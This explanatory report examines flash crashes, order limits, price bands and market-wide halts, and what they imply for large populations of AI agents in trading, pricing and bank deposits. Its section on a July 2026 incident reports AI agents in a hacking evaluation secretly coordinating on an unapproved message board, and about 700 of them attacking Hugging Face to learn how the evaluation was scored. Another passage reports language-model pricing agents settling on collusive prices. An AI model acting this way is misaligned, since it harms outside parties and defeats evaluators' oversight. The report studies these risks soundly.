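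The researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek's habits under many other assumptions, and the results vary as this arithmetic suggests.

| Change to the simulation | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Half as much buying from value investors | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much buying | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Price impact does not rise with volatility | 9.2% | 13.4% |
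| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own interval, from 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| The three models in equal numbers | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| A price band and trading pause like those of US exchanges | 9.2% | 12.9% |

The agents made the crash worse in every version, which is the most reliable part of the finding. How much worse depended on the buyers and on timing. Agents with their own intervals added about half as much to the fall as agents that all decided every four minutes. When agents split each sale into four smaller orders, as an execution algorithm would, the fall was reduced to 11.2%. Real agents run by different people on different schedules are closer to these versions than to the standard one. But faster models made the crash much deeper, and agents are likely to get faster.

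The simulation uses a formula in place of human buyers, which could bias the result in either direction. People who see shares in a sound company fall by 17% may buy far more eagerly than the formula does, or may override an agent that is about to sell. But real buyers can also leave the market, as market makers did on 6 May 2010, while the formula's buyers buy more as the price falls. Most of the agents' decisions are also looked up from the earlier measurements. In a smaller check, after the false report, Luna made each decision live while its own agents were moving the price, and the market crashed in as many runs as before.

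### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena also tested two limits written in ordinary code, which the language model cannot override. One blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within a minute. The other caps the agent's position and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%. In the crash with an outside seller, either limit alone reduced the price fall from 17.3% to 9.2%, the same as without any agents.

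This success is partly true by definition, since the agents made the crash worse by selling and the limits stop them from selling. Less obviously, the limit has to stop the agent without selling what it holds. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss order at the same 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds.

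The freeze can also interrupt trading on calm days, because the agents' own trades can set it off. On average, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times per calm hour and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Under both limits, Gemini's agents traded less than half as much as before, mainly because the cap equalled their starting position and kept them from buying more. Doubling the cap restored their trading without noticeably weakening the limits.

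In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, value investors provide the buying, so switching off every agent when the limits are reached does little harm. The simulation therefore cannot show what happens when a market depends on those agents. If agents had posted most of the waiting bids, freezing them all after a sharp fall would have emptied the order book, as automatic shutdowns helped to do in August 2015.

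## What trading halts, order limits and testing rules have achieved

The order limits that worked in simulated markets resemble those that regulators already impose on real firms. These limits can stop a faulty program, but a price fall in which every program works as designed requires rules that apply to all traders at once, such as price bands and market-wide halts.

### Limits on what one firm can send

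The main American rule for firms is the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which traders call the Market Access Rule. The commission proposed it in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash of 6 May, and adopted it that November. It covers brokers that connect to an exchange or let customers connect through them.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker has to control the financial limits itself, review at least once a year whether its controls work, and have its chief executive certify the result. The rule does not require trading algorithms to be tested. The limits it requires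 "in the aggregate" apply to the total exposure of one customer or one broker.

Knight Capital had been subject to the rule for more than a year when its router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), the router had only 212 customer orders to fill. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them. The account that received the trades was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's overall exposure. A working cap would have stopped the router long before Knight built up the positions listed in the SEC's order, about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. The failure was therefore more in Knight's compliance than in the rule. The commission also criticised the firm's annual review, which had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked.

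Firms still struggle to monitor total activity across their systems. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings by the American brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that run several separate control systems and never review them together, so they can miss a customer who sends too many messages spread over several connections. Nobody publishes how many erroneous orders the limits reject, so the public can't see most of their successes.

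In 2015 the CFTC proposed that firms trading futures by algorithm should follow set standards for developing and testing their programs. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general risk principles for exchanges instead.

### What European firms have to test

European law has gone further since January 2018, when the directive MiFID II took effect. Its technical standard for algorithmic traders, known as RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Before a firm uses a new or substantially changed algorithm, its tests must ensure that the algorithm:

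- does not behave in unintended ways;
- complies with the standard and with the trading venue's rules;
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off.

The firm may test in its own environment or in one that a vendor or exchange provides, as long as the environment is separate from live trading. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that cancels any or all of its waiting orders immediately.

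The requirement not to contribute to disorderly trading concerns the whole market, but each firm tests its own programs separately. Programs like those in the earlier feedback example could pass these tests, because each does little harm until many similar ones trade at the same time.

In an annual stress test, a firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. This prepares the firm for a surge in messages like that of 6 May 2010, but not for buyers leaving the market, as they also did that day.

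Exchanges have their own standard, RTS 7, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). Exchanges must require members to certify having tested their algorithms against disorderly conditions, and must offer either a realistic simulation or test symbols, which are dummy securities for practice trading. But according to the recitals, members need not use these facilities, and exchanges need not check whether the members' tests were adequate.

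| Rule | What somebody must test | Does it test how many firms' programs behave together? |
|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | The broker's own order and credit controls, every year | No |
| RTS 6, before use | One firm's algorithm | No, although a firm may simulate other traders |
| RTS 6, every year | One firm's capacity at twice its own recent peaks | No |
| RTS 7 | Members' algorithms, on the members' own word | No |
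| US Regulation SCI | Exchanges' backup systems, together with selected members | No, it tests connections and not trading behaviour |

None of these rules requires a system-level test. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, comes closest because it requires exchanges to coordinate their backup tests across the industry, but those tests show whether firms can still connect after a disaster.

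ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' order controls after the fall in Nordic shares on 2 May 2022. On 26 February 2026 it published the newest guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which it describes as non-binding. ESMA (2026) lists retraining a machine-learning component and replacing a data feed among the changes after which firms should consider new tests. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm lets a program trade 1% more each week, the program trades 68% more after a year, even though no single step looks important.

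The briefing separates soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override. In 2022, a Citigroup trader entered an erroneous $444 billion order. British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that no hard block existed to reject the whole basket. ESMA also expects firms to apply size limits to the original order as well as to the small orders that an execution algorithm makes from it, because a huge mistaken order could otherwise pass as thousands of small orders that each look reasonable.

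These are sensible measures for dealing with errors. The briefing also recommends that, when firms set order limits, they consider the signals that AI models produce, and it describes measuring the impact of their own orders during the day as good practice. But a firm that does both still learns only about its own trading.

European law is also meant to keep market makers in place. Firms that make markets by algorithm must agree to quote for at least half of the trading day, but the duty is suspended in "exceptional circumstances", which include disorderly trading and extreme volatility across most of a venue's instruments. The duty can therefore lapse when other traders most need buyers.

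### Price bands on single shares

A month after the flash crash, a new American rule paused trading in a share once its price had moved too far. It was later replaced by price bands known as Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which block trades outside a set range. In an example from the LULD Plan, the agreement under which the exchanges operate the system, a $25.00 share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. This is a band of 5% either way, which applies to Tier 1, the group containing large companies and some funds. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band is 10% for other securities above $3, and wider for cheaper ones.

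When the lowest offer drops to $23.75, the share enters a limit state, and a 15-second countdown to a pause begins. Buyers can stop the countdown by accepting every offer at that price, and sellers can stop it by cancelling those offers. After a pause, trading restarts with an auction. According to Moise (2023), the 15 seconds give a few buyers time to fill a momentary gap in liquidity, and the pause lets the price move further if there is a real reason for it to. A share can also enter a "straddle state", in which the best bid is below the band but the lowest offer is still inside it. Nobody can sell to that bid, and the state has no time limit.

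The strongest argument for the bands is that they directly block trades too far from the average price. On 6 May 2010, a 5% band would have blocked any trade in Accenture below about $38 until the average price fell or trading paused. The ban on stub quotes, in force since December 2010, would also have removed the one-cent bid.

The statistical evidence is favourable but limited. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price reversals were less frequent under the bands than before any such rule existed. They also found some evidence that the bands did better than the single-share pauses that preceded them. Markets were unusually turbulent from 2008 to 2010 and calmer afterwards, which weakens comparisons over time.

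Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, counted limit states, pauses and erroneous trades before and after the change. Pauses became rarer in Tier 1 and more frequent in Tier 2. The Tier 2 increase is unsurprising, since the old rule let most smaller shares move 30% before pausing them.

It is less clear that pauses calm traders. One comparison used Nasdaq order book records from June 2010 to June 2014 to set paused shares against similar ones that kept trading. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices find their new level, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. Broader research on volatility interruptions has found lower volatility but also lower liquidity, with weaker benefits when the cause was a market-wide event, the kind in which many programs sell together.

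The exchanges have revised their rules in response to the halts of August 2015, some of which happened because the day's first price band was centred on a misleading opening quote. A correction took effect in July 2016, and Xiong (2024) found that it greatly reduced unnecessary pauses and that liquidity before the remaining pauses improved. In 2019 the SEC approved removing the double-width bands after the opening, which had made it harder for prices to recover on the morning of the 2015 halts. The exchanges have also proposed an amendment to the LULD Plan that would move almost all exchange-traded products into Tier 1. This would halve the band for many funds, so their worst prices would be less extreme, but they might pause more often.

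### Halting everything at once

Pausing trading in one share can leave a market maker unable to hedge a position in a related fund. A market-wide halt avoids this by stopping all share trading at once. Whether one is triggered depends on how far the S&P 500 falls below its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
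| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the two lower levels can stop trading only once a day. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* gives the afternoon cut-off after which they no longer apply. These thresholds date from 2013. The earlier ones were based on the Dow Jones index, and a 10% fall no longer stopped trading after 2:30 p.m., so during the crash on 6 May 2010 only a 20% fall in the Dow would have triggered a halt. The S&P 500 fell as much as 8.6% below its previous close that afternoon. Today's rule would have halted trading for fifteen minutes near the low, far longer than the five-second pause in the E-mini after which prices recovered.

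The rule operated for the first time in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt, New York | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 | −7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 | −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 | −12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 | −5.2% |

On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. These lower closes don't show that the halts failed, because the news was real and a halt cannot change what companies are worth. Trading restarted in an orderly way each time, and the index did not collapse and rebound within minutes on any of the four days. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing their own system, and nobody can know what would have happened on those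 days without the halts. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022.

Three of the four market-wide trading halts in March 2020 came within six minutes of the opening. On each of those mornings, E-mini S&P 500 futures had already fallen by 5%, the overnight limit, so anyone willing to sell for less had to wait for the stock market to open. The limit therefore pushed selling into the first minutes of trading, when it could trigger a halt. CME later widened the overnight limit to 7%.

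### Selling before the door closes

A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. If traders know that trading will halt when prices fall to a certain level, some will want to sell before then. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave an early theoretical account of it in 1994.

From 1 January 2016, China halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% shortly after 1:10 p.m. Trading resumed about 15 minutes later, and the index reached the 7% threshold within about six minutes, closing the market. On 7 January both halts came within the first half hour, and the index took only about two minutes of trading to fall from the first threshold to the second. The regulator suspended the system that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect, in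 which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the threshold.

China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones, so anyone who didn't sell right after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day. The currency was also weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The CSI 300 fell another 5% on 11 January, after the halts had ended. The breaker probably sped up the two crashes, but the wider decline had other causes.

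In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain how a halt can lower prices even if nobody panics. Their model has optimists, who borrow to buy shares, and pessimists, who lend to them. While the market is open, optimists can sell gradually as the price falls and so always repay their loans. During a halt they cannot sell, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes. They must therefore pay off their loans before the halt starts by selling shares to the pessimists, who are the only buyers.

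Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100, pessimists think it is worth $90, and optimists own nine tenths of the wealth. In an open market the price would be close to $99. When trading halts, the pessimists must be willing to hold the shares that the optimists can no longer finance, so the price must be close to $90. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, the price falls towards the pessimists' value, which makes it more volatile and a halt more likely. The effect is strongest when pessimists own little, because the price then has furthest to fall.

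This argument applies to trading programs with little change, because a program that must keep its borrowing safe has to sell before a halt, however well it is written. The model leaves out the benefit regulators hope for, which is that a halt will give absent buyers time to arrive. It also assumes that without a halt traders could trade continuously at fair prices, which they cannot do in a flash crash.

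The evidence on price limits and trading halts is mixed. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* found no magnet effect around price limits on individual shares and some evidence that limits helped markets recover after crashes. The American exchanges' working group found no harmful rush before the halts of March 2020. Other research has found that price limits, especially limits on falls, work much worse in crises than in calm markets. A magnet effect is hard to detect because a price near its threshold has usually been falling fast already. A fair test would compare such falls with equally fast ones that had no threshold nearby, but the four American halts are too few for this.

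### Auctions in place of a race

Halts interrupt trading only after a large move. Budish, Cramton and Shim, whose account of the speed race is described above, proposed a change to the market that would apply all day. Their frequent batch auction collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at one price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

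Holding an auction every tenth of a second would remove most of the reward for speed. If a trader's equipment is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than everyone else's, the advantage matters only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of an interval, or 0.1% of the time. Traders would also compete on price instead of speed. Those who wanted a market maker's outdated offer would have to outbid each other, which would push the price close to the new value. The market maker would lose little and could afford to offer more shares.

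Evidence from real markets is thin because no large exchange has replaced continuous trading with auctions this short. Cboe runs periodic auctions in Europe and, since 2022, on one of its American exchanges, but they operate alongside continuous order books, where traders can still race each other. Taiwan's exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, but it did so in the middle of the pandemic turmoil, which makes a clean comparison difficult. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a separate American plan to send many small investors' orders to short auctions.

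Auctions would probably give market makers less reason to withdraw, but they would not remove the feedback between programs that sell because the price has fallen. With an auction every tenth of a second, ten rounds of such selling can pass in one second, too fast for a person to intervene. An interval of several minutes would give people time to intervene, and the reopening auctions after halts already work this way.

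### Have the rules prevented another 6 May?

Regulators have added many rules since the 2010 crash in American shares, and no similar crash has happened since, but this is weak evidence that the rules prevented one. The E-mini traded for about 12.7 years before the crash and has traded for about 16.4 years since. If the risk had been constant throughout and one crash had happened by chance, there would have been a 44% chance of it falling in the earlier period.

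A comparison across markets offers a little more support for halts. Treasuries in 2014, spot sterling in 2016 and crypto in 2025 all had violent moves, and none of these markets had a halt covering all its venues. But other factors may have contributed, since sterling crashed in the middle of the night and crypto traders borrow far more than most investors in shares. Halts also don't always contain such moves. Hundreds of American securities plunged on 24 August 2015 despite price bands, and Swedish shares plunged in 2022 even though MiFID II already required exchanges to be able to halt trading.

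Some of the improvement may have come from better programs rather than from the rules. Knight's loss forced it to seek a rescue within days, and it agreed to merge with a competitor before the end of the year. That gave every other trading firm a reason to check its own software, whatever the law required. Such checks may well explain why there have been few disasters like Knight's. They explain less about why the 2010 crash has not been repeated, because the fastest programs in the E-mini did not malfunction that day. Better programs could have helped to prevent a repeat only by responding more to market conditions. For example, an execution algorithm can slow down when its own sales are moving the price. FINRA lists checks of this kind among effective practices, but nobody outside the brokers knows how many large orders now use them.

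The third possible explanation is chance. The 6 May 2010 crash happened when an unusually large sale took place while traders were nervous, and a long gap before the next such coincidence would not be surprising.

The evidence is strongest for the rules' direct effects. Price bands and the ban on stub quotes have made a one-cent trade in a large company's shares close to impossible during the trading day, and order limits stop many errors before they reach an exchange. The evidence that the new rules have prevented a market-wide flash crash is much weaker. The E-mini's Stop Logic, the safeguard that most plausibly ended the 2010 crash, was already in place before it.

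### Longer hours and new thresholds

In April 2025 ESMA published draft standards for circuit breakers, which then went to the European Commission for approval. According to PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers*, exchanges would have to consider volatility, liquidity and the depth of the order book when they set thresholds, and give regulators and the public clearer information about them. If the theory of the magnet effect is right, publishing exact thresholds could draw prices toward them. However, research on volatility interruptions found that disclosure made no difference, perhaps because traders can work out the thresholds from past prices.

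The larger change in America is the longer trading day. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, which planned to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays. A few months later it approved a 22-hour day for NYSE Arca, subject to conditions. Nasdaq applied for a 23-hour day in December 2025.

The price bands and market-wide halts were designed for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Trading is thinner at night, so a sale moves the price further, as happened with sterling in 2016. One warning came on 5 August 2024, when Japanese shares had their worst day since 1987. Blue Ocean, a venue for trading American shares overnight, stopped trading and cancelled some of the night's trades, including sales that many South Korean investors thought they had made.

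Extending the bands into the night would be complicated. The last average price stays in force while a share isn't trading, so at three in the morning a band could be centred on a price that is hours old and would block the first trades that responded to real news.

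## What the trading record implies for large populations of AI agents

Regulators make trading firms test their programs one at a time and use trading halts to deal with what those tests miss. Companies test AI agents in much the same way, giving each agent many tasks and releasing it if it succeeds often enough.

Evidence that each agent is reliable does not limit how much harm many agents could do together if they receive the same signals and act in an environment that their own actions change. The events of 6 May 2010 are enough to establish this, because the 16 fastest accounts in the E-mini traded much as they had on the days before, and the market still collapsed. Tests of single agents can therefore give the same results whether or not the population is safe, though this does not mean that large populations of agents will fail.

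By the rule of three, an agent that runs for 3,000 trial days without a failure probably fails on fewer than one day in 1,000. If a company then releases 10,000 copies, the trial result is consistent with up to about ten copies failing on an average day, and also with all 10,000 failing together once in 1,000 days. Neither case accounts for a crash in which no copy fails.

### Four conditions

Judging by the market breaks since 1987, a population of reliable agents becomes dangerous under these conditions:

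- **Many agents respond alike.** Programs with similar strategies took part in far more of the breaks than faulty programs did. Similarity can also help, as it did in currency trading.
- **The response feeds back through something that all the agents read.** In markets this is the price. Feedback is dangerous when each reaction adds to the original move and calming when it opposes it.
- **The loop runs faster than people can step in.** A collapse does not require speed, as October 1987 showed, but speed decides whether anybody can stop it.
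- **Reserves are thin.** In a market, the reserve is the orders waiting in the book.

A chain reaction requires both feedback and similar responses. Speed and reserves determine how far it goes. The table applies these conditions to three activities that companies are starting to hand to agents.

| | Trading | Shopping and setting prices | Moving bank deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar responses | Likely after strong news, less so otherwise | Likely among agents on the same model | Likely, since all compare the same interest rates |
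| What all the agents read | One price, updated constantly | Many separate prices | Interest rates and news about the bank |
| Usual direction of feedback | Either | Mostly calming | Calming for rates, dangerous for fear |
| Time for people to react | Minutes or less | Hours or days | Hours |
| Reserve | Waiting orders, which can vanish | Goods in stock | The bank's liquid assets |

### How alike are AI agents?

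Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Part of the excess comes from wrong answers that are tempting enough to fool people too. But errors were also highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even across companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

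A test question has one right answer and a trading decision usually has none, so this is indirect evidence about what agents would do. The trading experiments described earlier are more direct, but their results differ. The seven models that Ross and colleagues tested were equivalent to about two independent ones. Wang and Saxena's three models, however, had quite different habits when told only that the price had moved. In the European Central Bank's fund experiment, even copies of a single model formed different beliefs about each other.

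These results are consistent if agents differ when the evidence is ambiguous and agree when it is strong. In Wang and Saxena's tests, all three models usually sold everything after a false report of bad news. If so, a regulator who measured the agents on a quiet day would find varied behavior, and much of that variety would disappear after the first alarming headline.

Nobody can yet say with confidence how many independent agents a large population is equivalent to. Two is a fair guess for several models valuing the same stock from the same data, but it is probably too low for agents with different customers and instructions. Even weak similarity between agents matters in a large population, because a correlation of 0.1 between them limits the effective number of independent agents to ten.

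Firms also depend on the same suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey of British financial firms, reports that three companies account for 54% of the firms' relationships with model providers. Even if those three had equal shares and the rest were spread over many small suppliers, two relationships picked at random would share a provider about one time in ten. For cloud computing, the top three account for 79%, and the same calculation gives at least one in five. These figures count relationships, not the amount of work each provider does.

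A supplier can also change many agents on the same day by updating a model they share. Each firm would have to notice the change through its own tests, but The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of survey respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems. Firms relying on the same vendor's assurances would also share its mistakes.

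### How much authority agents have so far

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published the survey on 26 October 2026. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI. Most of the detailed findings describe only the 105 firms that answered in full, not the whole industry.

Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that about 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

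These numbers suggest that a crash caused by AI agents is unlikely today, but that could change quickly because activity is concentrated. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important. Even a group of fewer than 10% of 105 firms could include several of the largest.

A June 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, gives much higher figures, mainly because "agent" and "autonomy" have no agreed meaning. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, so about 58% of firms had autonomous agents. In the British survey, 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The two results could nearly agree if the Alliance counted agents that act only within limits.

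Ordinary customers may give AI agents authority sooner than firms do. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA noted that agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents. It also reported that four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help them invest. Most probably asked a chatbot and then traded themselves, so orders based on similar advice are spread over hours or days. An agent with account access removes that delay. Since 2024 the crypto exchange Coinbase has offered developers tools that give an agent its own wallet, but some banks, according to Business Quarter, restrict outside automated access to customers' accounts.

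### Agents that trade

Trading meets the four conditions most fully, but firms have so far let agents do little of the trading. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

Agents built on language models may also need minutes to decide, which is slow by market standards. They would therefore be more likely to deepen a fall that lasts several minutes than to cause one as quick as sterling's in 2016.

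How much agents deepen a fall in price depends on their combined holdings and how quickly buyers can absorb what they sell. Suppose that 20,000 customers of several brokers each hold 100 shares of a company through an agent, and that the company's shares normally trade 5 million times a day. If half the agents sell within ten minutes, they offer a million shares, nearly eight times the usual volume for ten minutes. A broker testing the agent for a single customer would miss the problem, because an order for 100 shares fills at the best price. Position limits would not help, because no customer holds much.

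The agents would do less harm if some bought while others sold, as two of the three models in Wang and Saxena's tests tended to do. A mixed population could therefore be much safer than copies of one model, as long as the models still trade differently when bad news arrives.

### Agents that shop and set prices

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' programs entered a well-known pricing loop. Michael Eisen, a biologist in California, noticed that both sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a book on genetics, for over a million dollars each. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy it from the first if anyone ordered.

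Each rule makes sense if the other price doesn't change. Together they multiplied the price by 1.268 each round. At that rate a $50 book passes $23 million after 55 rounds, and Eisen saw a peak of about $23.7 million before somebody intervened. Feedback and a lack of human attention, two of the trading conditions, were present. The loop took weeks because the sellers updated their prices about once a day, and it did little harm because buyers could shop elsewhere.

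Ordinary shopping has strong brakes of this kind. When a price rises, shopping agents buy less or switch to another seller. Each shop also has its own prices and stock, so a mistake in one reaches the others slowly. If the most popular shopping agent suddenly favours one brand of kettle, the brand sells out and the agents order another. A sudden rush on essential goods would be worse, because agents that treat falling stock as a reason to buy early would deepen the shortage.

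Pricing agents may do more harm by keeping prices too high than by causing crashes. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting pricing software. In places with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted it. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that language models setting prices for rival firms quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

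These findings support the broader inference, since testing one pricing agent with its rivals' prices held fixed would not reveal the effect. They also show that the trading record is a biased guide to what can go wrong. A flash crash is easy to see because the price recovers, but if every seller's price is 5% too high for years, there is no rebound to show what the right price would have been.

### Agents that move bank deposits

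Depositors can cause a run without any software. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed it. In 2008 Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, lost about $17 billion over ten days before it failed. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies that knew the same investors and exchanged warnings online. They had similar information and could move money within minutes. Each customer was right to withdraw, because nearly all the deposits exceeded the insured limit.

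Agents could bring the same speed to households and to decisions not driven by fear. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay poor interest because moving them is a nuisance, and banks rely on this. International rules require a bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive thirty days of stress, and typically assume that households withdraw 5% to 10% of their deposits in that time. A bank with £10 billion of household deposits would thus plan for withdrawals of at most about £1 billion from these customers over the thirty days.

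Now suppose agents manage a fifth of those deposits, and a competitor raises its interest rate by half a percentage point. If the agents all move the money, £2 billion leaves the bank, perhaps within a day, even though no agent has made a mistake and no customer has lost confidence in the bank. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees financial stability, warned in November 2026 that agents could speed up movements of deposits and leave less time to respond, even if each system worked as intended.

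The feedback in this example is stabilising, however, because the bank can stop the outflow by matching the higher rate, which costs it £50 million a year if it pays half a percentage point more on all £10 billion. The feedback becomes dangerous if agents or their owners treat the outflow as a sign that the bank is weak. The bank may then have to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a real reason to leave. In the fund experiment, the Q-learning programs sometimes left together even when the fund was sound.

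Agents could also make runs rarer. In Britain, where deposit insurance covers up to £120,000 at each bank, an agent could spread a household's £300,000 over three banks so that all of it is insured. Fully insured depositors have little reason to run. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, since no bank has yet faced a large population of agents that hold its deposits.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

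In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking ability became connected without any price or market. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

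The incident is weak evidence for the claim about reliable agents, because these agents were not reliable: they broke into another company, which nobody intended. It is better evidence about coupling, meaning the ways programs affect one another. Exchange operators know that programs on their order book affect one another, because the order book exists for trading. OpenAI's evaluation rested on the assumption that its agents could not affect one another, but each sent or shared about 58 items on average.

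The count of 700 is not enough to explain why so many agents took part. The plan may have spread through the messages, or similar models facing the same task may have reached the same idea separately. Cutting off communication would prevent only the spread through messages. About 500 agents on the board did not join, so whatever the agents had in common did not determine what each would do.

People had time to intervene, unlike in a flash crash, but they did not know there was anything to stop. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Even a fairly slow loop can therefore move too fast for people to stop it in time if nobody is monitoring the link between the agents.

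The Bank of England has drawn a similar lesson. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites recent incidents, which its summary does not name, as showing how hard it is to control both single agents and the dynamics among many agents.

### What researchers and officials conclude

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure among AI agents: failure to coordinate when they share a goal, conflict when their goals differ, and collusion against other people's interests. It also lists factors that make these failures more likely, including unstable dynamics like those in the 2010 flash crash. Much of its evidence comes from historical comparisons and small experiments, so it does little to show how likely any of the failures are.

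*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. At each step, the organisation deploying an agent can apply fewer of the useful controls itself. Exchanges fit the middle category, and their rules let them halt all trading. Shopping agents will mostly work on the open internet, where nobody can halt them all.

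The July incident complicates this ranking. OpenAI controlled all the agents in its evaluation, which should make control easiest, but the harm still reached an outside company. The authority to stop agents helps only if somebody sees what they are doing.

Breeden (2026) went furthest among officials in *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' conference in Sintra. She said that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, so authorities must ask whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together. She suggested a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, CNA interpreted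 the speech as a possible departure from the Bank's long-held view that existing rules were enough.

The trading record gives some support to a market-wide switch, since the five-second pause in the E-mini may have ended the 2010 crash. But a switch triggered only by a faulty model would not have operated on 6 May 2010, because investigators found no malfunction among the fastest programs. A trigger based on prices would not depend on finding a fault, but American share markets already have one. Also, if agents supply many of the waiting bids, switching off only the agents would remove buyers just when sellers need them, as automatic shutdowns did in August 2015.

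A switch for agents alone would also require exchanges to know which orders come from agents. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping the value they can move, and preparing to cut them off in dangerous situations. Caps would be especially useful for deposits, because they slow every agent without anyone having to decide which is at fault.

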